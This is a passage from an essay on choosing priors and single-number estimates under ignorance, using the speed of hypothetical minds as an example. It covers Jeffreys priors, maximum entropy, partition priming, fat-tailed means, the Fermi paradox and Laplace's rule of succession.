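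All three spreads also give zero credence to R = 1, because a smooth spread over a continuous range gives zero credence to any single value. Anyone who adopts one of these supposedly agnostic priors is therefore already certain that some possible mind is quicker than the best human, which was the existence question. No evidence could change that, because a credence of zero stays at zero. Anyone who wants to leave the question open has to give R = 1 some positive credence. "Either it is 1 or it isn't" suggests one half, but that figure again depends on how we list the possibilities.

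### Changing the units

The statistician Harold Jeffreys and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the most serious attempt to repair the principle. They proposed that if a person is truly ignorant, some ways of redescribing the problem make no difference to them, and these should leave their prior unchanged. For a die, swapping the labels on the faces makes no difference, so the prior must stay the same under any swap, and it does so only if each face gets 1/6.

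For a quantity such as the average lifetime of a particle, the redescription is a change of units. BenZvi, in *Parameter Estimation*, a set of physics lectures, gives the derivation, which goes as follows:

1. Let g(t) be the density of credence at a lifetime of t seconds.
2. In another unit, the same lifetime is the number βt. For minutes, β is 1/60.
3. Changing the unit doesn't change the facts, so a small range of lifetimes must get the same credence in either unit.
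4. A person who knows nothing about the scale of the lifetime should use the same function g in both units. Together with step 3, this means that g(t) = β × g(βt), whatever β is.
5. The only functions that satisfy this have the form g(t) = constant/t.

The result is known as the Jeffreys prior for a scale. It gives equal credence to each tenfold range, so a lifetime between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 10 and 100. This is an even spread over the logarithm. (Jeffreys also had a more general rule, which derives a prior from a model of the measurements to come, but it is no use when nobody knows what a measurement would look like.) For a quantity with no natural zero, such as a position along a line, the corresponding redescription shifts the starting point, which leads to an ordinary even spread.

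The method gives the same probability for the cube factory whether we use edge length or face area, provided the range excludes zero. Suppose edges run from 1 to 3 cm. The probability that an edge is below 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 0.63. Face areas then run from 1 to 9 cm², and the probability that a face is below 4 cm² is log 4/log 9, which is also 0.63.

It also seems to settle the dispute about R in favour of 1,000, and it gives the same answer whether we start from R or from 1/R. But R has no units. Four years divided by one year is 4, whether we measure both in years or in seconds. So the argument has to start from something that does have units, presumably the time the mind takes. But the time the mind saves has units too, so the argument could just as well start from that.

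If we set aside cases in which the mind saves less than a millionth of the human's time, the time taken and the time saved both range from a millionth of the human's time to just under all of it. If we apply the Jeffreys prior to the time taken, the median is a thousandth of the human's time, and R is 1,000. If we apply it to the time saved, the median saving is a thousandth, and R is 1.001.

The philosopher Peter Milne found the same flaw in an older puzzle about wine and water, as van Fraassen reports. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The logarithmic method gives a probability of 0.27 that at least half is water when applied to water's share of the total, but 0.5 when applied to the ratio of wine to water. The method gives consistent answers when quantities are multiplied or raised to powers, which is all that the cubes required, but calculating the amount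 of wine from the amount of water also involves subtraction.

In a 1973 paper that Norton quotes, Jaynes suggested that the wine-and-water problem may be "overdetermined", meaning that it leaves so much unspecified that no prior could stay the same under every redescription. Norton proves that this can happen, and the proof is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1.

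We could just as well describe the problem using 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. If we are equally ignorant about both, our credence that x is below 0.2 must equal our credence that it is above 0.8. We could also use 1 − √(2x − x²), which likewise runs from 1 down to 0 and gives back x if we apply it twice. This formula turns 0.2 into 0.4, so our credence that x is below 0.2 must also equal our credence that it is above 0.4. Both equalities hold only if we have no credence between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument from other starting points removes the credence from every other part of the range, although the total is supposed to be 1.

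Norton also objects to step 4 of the derivation. Someone who measures in minutes and someone who measures in seconds both know that one number will be 60 times the other, so they are not in quite the same state of knowledge. This objection seems minor by comparison, because even if we grant Jaynes the step, we still need to know which quantity to apply it to.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy, a method for people who know something but not much. They choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit what they know. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign changed (−Σ p log p). With natural logarithms, two outcomes at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, while outcomes at 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33.

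Forssén and Phillips (2019), in *Ignorance pdfs*, use the example of a die that averages 2.5 over a very large number of rolls, when a fair die would average 3.5. Many sets of probabilities would produce an average of 2.5. The set with the highest entropy assigns probabilities of roughly 0.35, 0.24, 0.17, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.05 to faces one through six.

The maximum entropy method works as if monkeys threw balls at random into boxes of equal size, one box for each outcome. We discard every arrangement of balls that conflicts with what we know, such as the average roll of a die, and keep the most common of the rest. This is a sensible way to avoid assuming more than the average implies. But someone had to decide to use one box for each face and make the boxes the same size, and with no other information the method just gives each of the n outcomes a probability of 1/n.

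For a continuous quantity, the formula explicitly includes the size of the boxes, called the measure. This ensures that the answer won't change when we redescribe the quantity. Forssén and Phillips say that the measure usually comes from arguments about invariance, but those arguments failed to settle R. If we know only the bounds, the prior with the highest entropy is the measure itself, rescaled to add up to 1. So boxes of equal width in R give a median of 500,000, and boxes of equal width in log R give 1,000.

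Knowing the mean of R would narrow the possibilities considerably, but anyone who already knew it would have little need for the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that there is no general theory of which outside facts to use.

### Ranges with no upper end

Most quantities that describe unknown minds have no set upper bound, and without one, an even spread is not a probability distribution. Probabilities must add up to 1, but if infinitely many stretches of equal length all have the same probability, the total is infinite when that probability is positive and zero when it is zero. The same problem arises with infinitely many possible minds.

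Statisticians call such a spread an improper prior, and they often use one. BenZvi explains that this is acceptable when estimating a quantity, if the credences add up to 1 once the data are in. Someone who has no data cannot meet that condition.

Choosing a bound and then raising it does not help either. If credence is spread evenly over R up to a billion, values below a million get 0.1 per cent of it. With a bound of a trillion, they get 0.0001 per cent. As the bound rises, the credence that R is below any given number shrinks towards zero, so a person who claimed to know nothing becomes increasingly sure that R is larger than any number they can think of. Spreading credence evenly over log R has the same problem, although the credence shrinks more slowly. Spreading it evenly over 1/R avoids the problem, because 1/R is a share of the human's time and lies between 0 and 1 however fast the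 mind is. The median of R is then exactly 2, and the mean is infinite.

### Favouring simple hypotheses

One way to handle an infinite list of hypotheses is to give them unequal credence. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program that would generate the observations, and halving its weight for every extra binary digit in the program. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to no more than 1, even for an infinite list.

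The length of a program depends on the programming language. A hypothesis that takes 10 binary digits in one language may take 30 in another, which changes its weight from about one in a thousand to one in a billion. Such gaps are limited, because any program in one language can run in the other with a translator of fixed length in front of it. The choice of language therefore matters little once there is enough data, but without any data it completely determines the weights.

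Carnap's priors also depended on language. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the philosopher Imre Lakatos's objection that scientific progress often changes the language of science and would therefore change the probabilities. This is a particular problem for abilities that nobody has conceived of. Human languages have short names for things humans have thought of, but such an ability would probably take a very long description, if anyone could describe it at all, and so would get a tiny prior. Beings who had the ability might well have a short word for it.

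### Whether ignorance is a probability at all

Norton draws a different lesson from these failures. He thinks the principle of indifference is close to a platitude, since people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should believe each to the same degree. In his view, the mistake is to assume that complete ignorance must be represented by probabilities.

The man of unknown nationality can illustrate his argument. If we are completely ignorant, we should believe to the same degree that the man is from France, from Ireland, from Great Britain and from the British Isles. If this degree is a probability p, then p = p + p, because the British Isles are Ireland plus Great Britain, so p must be 0. But then the probabilities for France, Ireland and Great Britain add up to 0, when they should add up to 1.

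Norton instead assigns a single degree of belief, which he calls I, to every claim that logic alone does not make true or false. I is not a number and cannot be added, so the contradiction never arises.

This describes complete ignorance well, but it is very hard to use. A person in this state believes that R is above 2 exactly as strongly as that R is above 999,999, though the second claim implies the first and not the other way round. They cannot work out a mean or a median. In a longer version of the paper, Norton shows that the state is also incompatible with Bayesian updating, so the person cannot use Bayes' rule to reach a better-informed state.

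Defenders of the principle of indifference reply that equal credence is a policy for managing ignorance, because any unequal assignment would imply knowledge that the person doesn't have. But a spread that is even over R is very uneven over log R and 1/R, so every available choice of prior for R implies such knowledge.

Subjective Bayesians have a better answer: people may choose their priors freely wherever the evidence leaves room, and they need not claim that a prior expresses ignorance. We can instead think of a prior as a commitment about how to bet now and how much to revise our beliefs when evidence arrives. Norton observes that the permitted priors, taken together, still treat the possibilities alike, since for every prior that favours one possibility, another favours its rival equally. But someone who picks one prior from the set favours some possibilities over others. Using the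 whole set to represent a single person's beliefs is a separate proposal.

This answer seems right, and it means giving up on neutrality. A person who spreads credence evenly over log R must think that R is as likely to be below 10 as above 100,000. They may have good reasons for this, perhaps from experience with other quantities that span many orders of magnitude, and then we should discuss those reasons. Without such reasons, they can't defend the figure of 1,000 by saying that they assumed nothing.

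### How the list shapes people's estimates

Many of the numbers people give are not commitments in this sense, because they change with the wording of the question. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split across whatever events the questioner lists. They suspect that people start from an equal split and adjust it too little. Over five studies, they found the effect with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

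Fox had published related experiments with Yuval Rottenstreich two years earlier. Half the participants might be asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. The other half might be asked how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, which suggests seven. Ding and Feldman collected the original figures in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. When people knew little or nothing about the subject, 49 per cent of the 53 who saw the second kind of wording gave exactly 1/n, compared with 19 per cent of the 41 who saw the first kind. The effect remained when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate, people gave a median probability of success of 0.40 with the two-way wording and 0.23 with the wording that brought the other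 candidates to mind.

Those samples were small. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies online with 603 Americans, and most of the effects reappeared but were weaker. They found no consistent support for one of the questions about unfamiliar subjects or for the study in which people chose whether to take a bet.

Other experiments have found the effect where money was at stake. The Journalist's Resource describes a market in which people traded bets on the weather. A bet that the temperature would be above 20°C had an average price of 0.707. When the organisers split it into one bet on 20 to 24°C and another on above 24°C, the two prices added up to 0.85. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the effect persists when people can give a lower and an upper probability.

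*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) lists options traders, attorneys, medical professionals and car mechanics among the groups in which researchers have found the effect, and offers a simple model of it. In the model, each person has a private probability for every event, raises each probability to a power λ, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 1, they report what they believe, and if λ is 0, they report equal probabilities. Most of the evidence suggests a value in between.

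Suppose someone privately gives a probability of 0.1 to the existence of abilities that nobody has conceived of, and their λ is 0.5. If an interviewer asks for the probabilities of "yes, such abilities exist" and "no, they don't", the person will give "yes" 0.25. If the interviewer divides "yes" into three kinds of ability that the person considers equally likely, the probabilities given for the three will add up to 0.37. If the interviewer divides "no" into three instead, the person will give "yes" 0.16.

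## Mean, median or most likely value

Choosing a prior may not settle which single number to report. With credence spread evenly over log R, the median of R is 1,000 and the mean is about 72,000, and either could pass as a best guess. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes a complaint from Engelberg, Manski and Williams that people who ask for a "best prediction" do not define "best". Some forecasters then report a mean and others a median or a mode, and readers can't tell which. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which figure to report or how much each kind of error will be penalized.

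### What an error costs

The five guesses at R in the earlier example were 2, 2, 6, 40 and 950. Suppose one person thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right, which gives 2 a credence of 0.4 and the other values 0.2 each. They must pick one number, and there are at least three ways to score a wrong answer.

| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
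| 2 (mode) | 180,033 | 198.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 (median) | 178,465 | 197.2 | 0.8 |
| 200 (mean) | 140,829 | 300.0 | 1 |

The mean is the best estimate if the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size, the median if the penalty grows in proportion to its size, and the most likely value (the mode) if all misses are equally bad.

The first two results hold for any distribution with a finite mean and a finite average squared error, and the proofs are short. For squared error, call the mean m, the guess g and the true value X. The error X − g is the sum of X − m and m − g. Squaring that sum and averaging over X gives

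average of (X − g)² = average of (X − m)² + (m − g)².

The cross term, 2(X − m)(m − g), averages to zero because deviations above and below the mean cancel. The guess appears only in the last term, which is smallest when g = m.

Raising a guess slightly reduces the absolute error by the amount of the change if the true value is above the guess, and increases it by the same amount if the true value is below. Raising the guess therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the credence lies above it, and lowering it does so as long as more than half lies below. Neither condition holds at the median, so the median minimizes the expected absolute error.

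The same argument applies when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. If guessing too low is nine times as bad per unit as guessing too high, raising the guess reduces the expected loss until only a tenth of the credence lies above it, so the best guess is the 90th percentile.

The mode is harder to defend for a quantity that varies continuously, because any exact guess has zero chance of being right. We could count a guess as right if it falls within some fixed distance of the truth. The best guess is then the value with the most credence within that distance on either side, and it approaches the mode as the distance shrinks. But Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove that no rule for penalising errors makes the mode itself the uniquely best guess for all continuous distributions, even if each has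 only one peak. The best guess also depends on how we measure distance. Gneiting cites medical statisticians who would call a prediction of two months' survival reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months, which sets the tolerance by ratio rather than difference.

Gneiting uses a simulation to show what goes wrong when forecasters aren't told how their errors will be scored. Three forecasters predict the price of a volatile asset 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always gives the true mean. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician wins easily on squared error. But on absolute error the pessimist scores 0.96 to her 0.97 (lower is better), and when errors are measured as a share of the forecast, the optimist scores 0.87 to her 0.97. If she had known which measure would be used each time,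 she could have scored 0.86 and 0.75 on these two measures with the same knowledge of the prices.

### Spreads of several orders of magnitude

If credence is symmetric around a single peak, the mean, median and mode are the same, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Estimates about unknown minds rarely have this shape. They tend to span orders of magnitude, with a lower bound but no obvious upper bound.

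The lognormal distribution is a convenient model for such estimates. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose the median is 1 and one standard deviation is a factor of 10, so that about two thirds of the credence lies between 0.1 and 10. These two values are equally far from the median on a logarithmic scale, but their average is 5.05. Averaging over all such pairs puts the mean above the median. The mean is e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is ln 10, or about 2.30, so the mean is e^2.65, or about 14.

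| One standard deviation | Mode | Median | Mean | Percentile of the mean | Share of the mean from the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 | 64th | 5% |
| A factor of 10 | 0.005 | 1 | 14 | 87th | 49% |
| A factor of 100 | 0.0000000006 | 1 | 40,000 | 99th | 99% |

Moving from the second row to the third raises a person's mean almost 3,000-fold, even though they have learned no reason to expect large values and have only become less sure, equally in both directions. The arithmetic is correct, because a quantity that cannot fall below zero has more room above the median than below it, and someone whose gains are proportional to the quantity should care about that. But the 40,000 depends almost entirely on the choice of σ, and without evidence it is very hard to justify a factor of 100 over a factor of 30.

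### When the mean is infinite

In a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the chance that a quantity exceeds any x above 1 is 1/x^a. The number a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. If the index is 1, the median is 2, since half of the credence lies above it. A tenth lies above 10 and a thousandth above 1,000.

The mean is infinite. The credence is a half between 1 and 2, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each time the values double, the credence halves, so every doubling adds the same amount to the mean (ln 2, or about 0.69), and the doublings never end. An even spread over 1/R gives R this same distribution, which is why the mean of R became infinite once R had no upper bound. The astrophysicist Richard Gott's rule for estimating how long something will last from its age so far also gives this distribution.

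When a distribution has no finite mean, the average of a sample is not a reliable guide. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that any finite sample has a finite average, but that this average varies enormously from one sample to the next. One of its examples is the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved. The estimated tail index is about 0.8, too low for a finite mean. The most intense war was between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s, with 382 deaths per 10,000, compared with 142 in the First World War.

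No war can kill more people than there are, so the true mean must be finite. But adding a ceiling does not help much in estimating the mean if the ceiling's value is unknown. With a tail index of 0.5, raising the ceiling from a million to a billion leaves the median at about 4 but increases the mean from 1,000 to about 32,000.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, conclude that nobody should make single-number forecasts of fat-tailed quantities. They regard anything with a tail index of 1 or less as not forecastable. With an index of about 1.13 the mean exists, but they calculate that it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate it as reliably as 30 observations estimate the mean of a bell curve. They recommend studying the tail itself, which can have stable properties even when the average does not. This is good advice for pandemics,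 their main subject, because a tail index can be estimated from records of past pandemics, but there are no such records for minds that nobody has observed.

### Changing the scale and adding up

The median's big advantage for a quantity like R is that it picks out the same value whether we work with R, log R or 1/R. Taking logarithms keeps the values in order and taking reciprocals reverses them, so the same value stays in the middle. The mean and the mode can change. The table shows the results for one person whose credence is spread evenly over log R, with each answer converted back into a value of R.

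| Quantity they estimate | R implied by the median | R implied by the mean | R implied by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1,000 | 72,000 | 1 |
| log R | 1,000 | 1,000 | No single mode |
| 1/R | 1,000 | 14 | 1,000,000 |

The most likely value of R is at one end of the range, and the most likely value of 1/R is at the other, though the person's beliefs are the same throughout. That seems reason enough not to use the mode for quantities of this kind. (The median's stability does not help in choosing a prior. The three even spreads over R had three different medians because they were three different states of belief.)

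The advantage of means is that they add up to the mean of the total. Suppose that each of ten unexplored valleys independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing 100 unknown species, and otherwise contains none. The median for each valley is 0, so the ten medians add up to 0. But there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one valley has the species, and the median for all ten together is 100. The mean is 10 for each valley and 100 for the total. This holds even when the quantities depend on one another, provided the means are finite. Anyone who has to budget for a total therefore needs means, because adding medians can give a budget of zero.

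### Expected utility

Decision theorists use a number called utility to measure how good or bad an outcome would be. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by credence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if following this advice.

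The expected utility of a quantity is usually different from the utility of its expected value. Suppose we care only about how soon a mind finishes a doctoral thesis that takes the best human four years. With even credence over log R, a mind with the mean R would finish in about half an hour, and one with the median R in about 35 hours. But the expected time is four years multiplied by the mean of 1/R, or three and a half months. The slow possibilities account for nearly all of it, because a mind with an R of 2 needs two years, while even the fastest mind can't save more than four years. If we cared instead about how many theses the mind could write in a decade, the mean of R would be the right figure.

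When damage starts only above a threshold, the mean, median and most likely value can all fail to show the risk. Suppose a town has a flood wall 4 metres high, and the river's peak next year will be 3 metres with probability 0.9 and 8 metres with probability 0.1. The median and mode are 3 metres and the mean is 3.5, all below the top of the wall, but the town still has a 10 per cent chance of flooding. If a flood would do $50 million of damage, preventing it is worth up to $5 million to a town that values money in proportion to its amount. Taleb and colleagues note that the Netherlands builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, not for the average.

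Sometimes the right figure for a decision happens to be the median. Suppose the quantity is a person's wealth, and each tenfold increase is worth as much to them as the one before, so utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. For any lognormal with a median of 1, the average logarithm is zero, so the gamble is worth exactly as much to this person as having 1 for certain, however wide the spread. Even the Pareto distribution with an infinite mean is worth only as much as having 2.7 for certain. But if utility grows without limit in proportion to the quantity, tiny probabilities of vast outcomes can determine the decision, as in the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging.

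### The Fermi paradox

The best-known case of best guesses leading to a false, or at least badly overconfident, conclusion concerns life on other planets. The galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem almost bound to exist, but we have seen no sign of any. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

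People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of these on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology appears, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this practice is largely responsible for the paradox, because it treats very uncertain factors as if we knew them exactly.

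Sandberg and colleagues start with a toy model in which nine factors multiply together to give the probability that intelligent life arises at any given star. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy was empty in 21.45 per cent of cases.

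The figure of 100 is the correct mean, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The mistake was to calculate the chance of an empty galaxy as if N were certain to be 100, which is like checking only the average height of the river against the wall. If each of the nine factors were 0.06 instead of 0.1, which would be unsurprising, the expected number of civilisations would fall from 100 to 1, and an empty galaxy would be quite likely. Using the median would not have helped much. The median in the toy model is about 9 civilisations, and if that number were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 1 in 7,000. The correct method is to calculate the chance of an empty galaxy for each possible value of N and then average the results, weighted by the probability of each value.

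In the full model, Sandberg and colleagues give each factor of the Drake equation a range based on current science. Most of the ranges cover one to three orders of magnitude, and the one for how long civilisations stay detectable covers eight. The great unknown is how often life begins. Nobody knows what volume of suitable chemicals it requires or how often the right reaction happens in them, so they use a lognormal with a median of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean of N is 27 million, and the median is 0.32. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy is 52 per cent, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is 38 per cent. (They count us as alone in the galaxy when N, which is itself an expected number, is below 1, and report that in a case they checked, this changes the answer by only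 about 1 per cent.)

The product of many uncertain factors often has a mean far above its median, so a mean in the millions alongside a median below 1 need not be an error. If seven independent lognormal factors each have a median of 1 and a geometric standard deviation of 10, their product also has a median of 1, but its mean is about 115 million.

To address the suspicion that they chose wide ranges to get the answer they wanted, Sandberg and colleagues also recombined published estimates for each factor at random. N then had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, yet the probability that we are alone was still 30 per cent for the galaxy and 10 per cent for the observable universe. When they account for the fact that we have seen nobody, the probabilities in the full model rise to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe,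 depending on what they assume we would have seen.

The criticism of point estimates holds whatever ranges one prefers, but the percentages depend on the ranges. The chance of being alone in the observable universe comes largely from the 50 orders of magnitude. It is still 32 per cent when all the other factors are set to the most optimistic values in the literature. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) finds that estimates of how easily life begins depend more on the choice of prior than on anything else, because we learn so little from life having appeared once on Earth. In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) reran the full model and got a 48 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 26 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they excluded values of N so low that even humanity would probably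 not exist, the figures fell to 32 and 2.4 per cent. This step assumes that our existence is evidence about how common civilisations are, which many philosophers and scientists deny, since nobody could have observed the alternative. Baak and Snoek acknowledge the dispute.

Even researchers who replace point estimates with ranges have to decide how to summarise the results. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model the probability that a signal from another civilisation would have reached Earth during the 65 years or so in which we could have received one. Over a wide range of parameters, their median probability is below 0.42, and it is below 0.06 if life elsewhere usually takes as long to develop as it did here. But someone who does not know which parameters are right needs the mean of these probabilities, weighted by credence. If the probability were 0.01 for 60 per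 cent of the parameter choices and 1 for the rest, the median would be 0.01, but the mean would be about 0.41 for someone with equal credence in each choice.

### Summarising forecasts

Forecasting sites face the same choice when they publish a single number. In 2022, 203 users of Metaculus predicted how many people would catch monkeypox that year. The site reported the median of their combined probability distribution, about 248,000 infections. *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post, argues that this was far too low for anyone planning a response. The same distribution gave a 10 per cent chance of at least 4.95 million infections, and its mean was at least 1.7 million, about seven times the median. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean about 2,300.

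The planner's case for the mean is that harm from an epidemic is roughly proportional to the number of people infected, so an outcome with twenty times as many infections should count twenty times as much. The median ignores how bad the worse half of the outcomes would be. If the 10 per cent chance of 5 million infections had been a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, the headline median would have been the same.

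Part of the case for the median is that bad answers affect it less. If 4 per cent of users enter a number a hundred times higher than everyone else's, as a joke or through carelessness, the mean becomes about five times the number the others entered. The post concedes this, but replies that the outliers are sometimes people who know something, and that a betting market would let them back their view with more money, whereas Metaculus gives their answers the same weight as everyone else's.

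Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate how to combine people's forecasts from how to summarise the result. A site could use medians across its users, to limit the influence of any one of them, and then publish the mean of the combined distribution. That mean still wouldn't be trustworthy, though. The figure of 1.7 million ignores the details of the distribution beyond the 95th percentile. Including them up to the 99th raises the mean to 4.7 million, nearly two thirds of which comes from the top 5 per cent of outcomes. Users set only a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the site's software filled in the rest. The post describes one user whose middle range of 743,000 to 15 million implied a mean of nearly 30 million, probably without the user noticing. The post recommends asking people directly for the expected number of cases and rewarding them for accuracy.

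Dates are an exception, as commenters discuss below the post. Someone waiting for a delivery usually wants to know the median arrival time. A more basic reason to avoid means here is that an event with even a small chance of never happening has an infinite expected date. Its median date is still finite as long as that chance is below one half.

### Whether either can be a default

The median is arguably the better default for reporting what someone believes about a single quantity. It always exists, it still marks the same value after a change of scale, and it hardly moves when someone revises a guess about the far tail. But it may not reflect the possibilities that matter here. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that R is exactly 1, meaning that no possible mind is quicker than the best human. Their median is 1 whether they put the other 0.4 on an R of 2 or on an R of a million. The mean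 is 1.4 in the first case and about 400,000 in the second, but it can depend almost wholly on the top 1 per cent of a distribution, where someone without evidence has the least to go on.

So neither should be a default for decisions. A person who needs to act should work out what each possible value would mean for them and average those consequences, which doesn't require a best guess of the quantity. If someone insists on a number for R and won't say what it is for, the least misleading answer is probably the median with two other percentiles and, separately, the credence that R is 1. Percentiles keep their meaning when converted to another scale. For an even spread over log R, the median would be 1,000, the 10th percentile 4 and the 90th percentile 250,000.

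## Base rates for things never observed

A base rate is how often something has been true among similar cases. It is usually the best substitute for direct evidence. We can be confident that Henry VIII had a spleen without examining him, because nearly all people have one. For things that nobody has ever observed, the count is zero. That count is still informative, and ten million failures to find something are stronger evidence than ten. But every method of turning it into a probability assumes something about how the cases were sampled, and for unknown minds those assumptions are hard to defend.

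### The rule of succession

Suppose biologists test ten species of deep-sea fish for an unknown sense and find it in none. The observed frequency is 0/10, but ten species aren't enough to be certain that an eleventh lacks it too. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this certainty. After s successes in n trials, it gives the next trial a probability of success of (s + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial our credence in p is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proof needs no calculus:

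1. Throw a marker at random onto a line that runs from 0 to 1. Its distance from the left end is p.
2. For each trial, throw a dart at random onto the same line. It counts as a success if it lands to the left of the marker, which has probability p.
3. After n trials, the marker and the n darts divide the line into n + 2 gaps.
4. The next dart is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, even though some are longer than others. We throw the marker and all the darts in the same way, so every left-to-right order is equally likely.
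5. If s darts lie to the left of the marker, so do s + 1 of the gaps. The probability of another success is therefore (s + 1)/(n + 2).

With no successes, the probability is 1/(n + 2), or 1/12 for the eleventh fish. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Carnap's figures of 2/3 and 3/4 for the third species come from the same formula. Laplace used the rule to put the odds of another sunrise at about 1.8 million to one, based on 5,000 years of sunrises. He immediately added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident.

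An even spread over p is a choice of prior, no more neutral than an even spread over R. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that an even spread over p usually makes unprecedented events look too likely, because it gives them a 50 per cent chance on the first trial. In 2003, the rule would have given even odds that the Gherkin, a newly finished tower in London, would collapse within a year. To correct this, the paper suggests adding a number M, chosen by looking at similar cases, to the denominator. The table compares four priors.

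| Prior | Before any trial | After 10 failures | After 98 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over p | 50% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Jeffreys's general rule (half an imaginary success and half a failure) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Repaired rule with M = 50 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Half the credence on p = 0, the rest spread evenly | 25% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The bottom row is for someone who isn't sure that success is possible at all, which is the usual position with unknown capabilities. After n failures, their credence that success is possible is 1/(n + 2). If it is possible, the chance of success on the next trial is also 1/(n + 2), so their overall probability of success on that trial is 1/(n + 2)². The other three priors give similar answers after 98 failures, but this one moves further away from them. Its estimate is about a twelfth of the top row's after 10 failures and a hundredth after 98.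 More failures therefore won't settle a disagreement between someone who holds this prior and someone who holds one of the others.

### What counts as a trial

Applying Laplace's rule also requires deciding what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as a single trial calculates a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her assistant treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52 per cent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. The two have the same data, but their choices of trial imply different priors. Before seeing any records, the seismologist would have given a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and her assistant 1/11.

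Sevilla and Erdil assume that earthquakes arrive at an unknown average rate, and they use the Jeffreys prior for a scale so that the unit of time makes no difference. This works if there has been at least one earthquake. If there have been none, it gives a probability of 1 that there will be none in any future period, however long, which they rightly call absurd. They therefore add an imaginary earthquake to the record. After T years without an earthquake, the chance of another t years without one is then T/(T + t), or 1/2 when t equals T. They warn that the formula is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

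Years are easy to count as trials, but for a cognitive ability, a trial might be an individual animal, a generation, a species or a planet with life on it. Open Philanthropy's report on when artificial general intelligence might arrive makes such choices explicit. Its method requires four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the number of imaginary successes, the date from which to start counting, and the definition of a trial. This is more transparent than using Laplace's rule unmodified, but the answer then depends mostly on these inputs.

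### Which cases are similar

Of roughly 6,500 known species of mammal, five lay eggs, which suggests that a newly reported mammal has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of laying eggs. But all five are monotremes, the group made up of the platypus and the echidnas, and if the new animal is a monotreme, it almost certainly lays eggs. The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and the counts alone don't show which to use.

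The problem is mild for mammals, because the narrower class is clearly better and people have examined some of its members. No such class exists for a mind unlike any that humans have conceived of. We have to choose a reference class by analogy, and that choice may determine the answer.

### Wolpert's count of species

Wolpert uses a base rate to argue that humans lack some of the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. His argument goes roughly as follows:

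1. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and every one of them lacked some of these abilities. We know this because human science and mathematics include things that no member of those species could understand.
2. We cannot tell directly whether humans have all the abilities.
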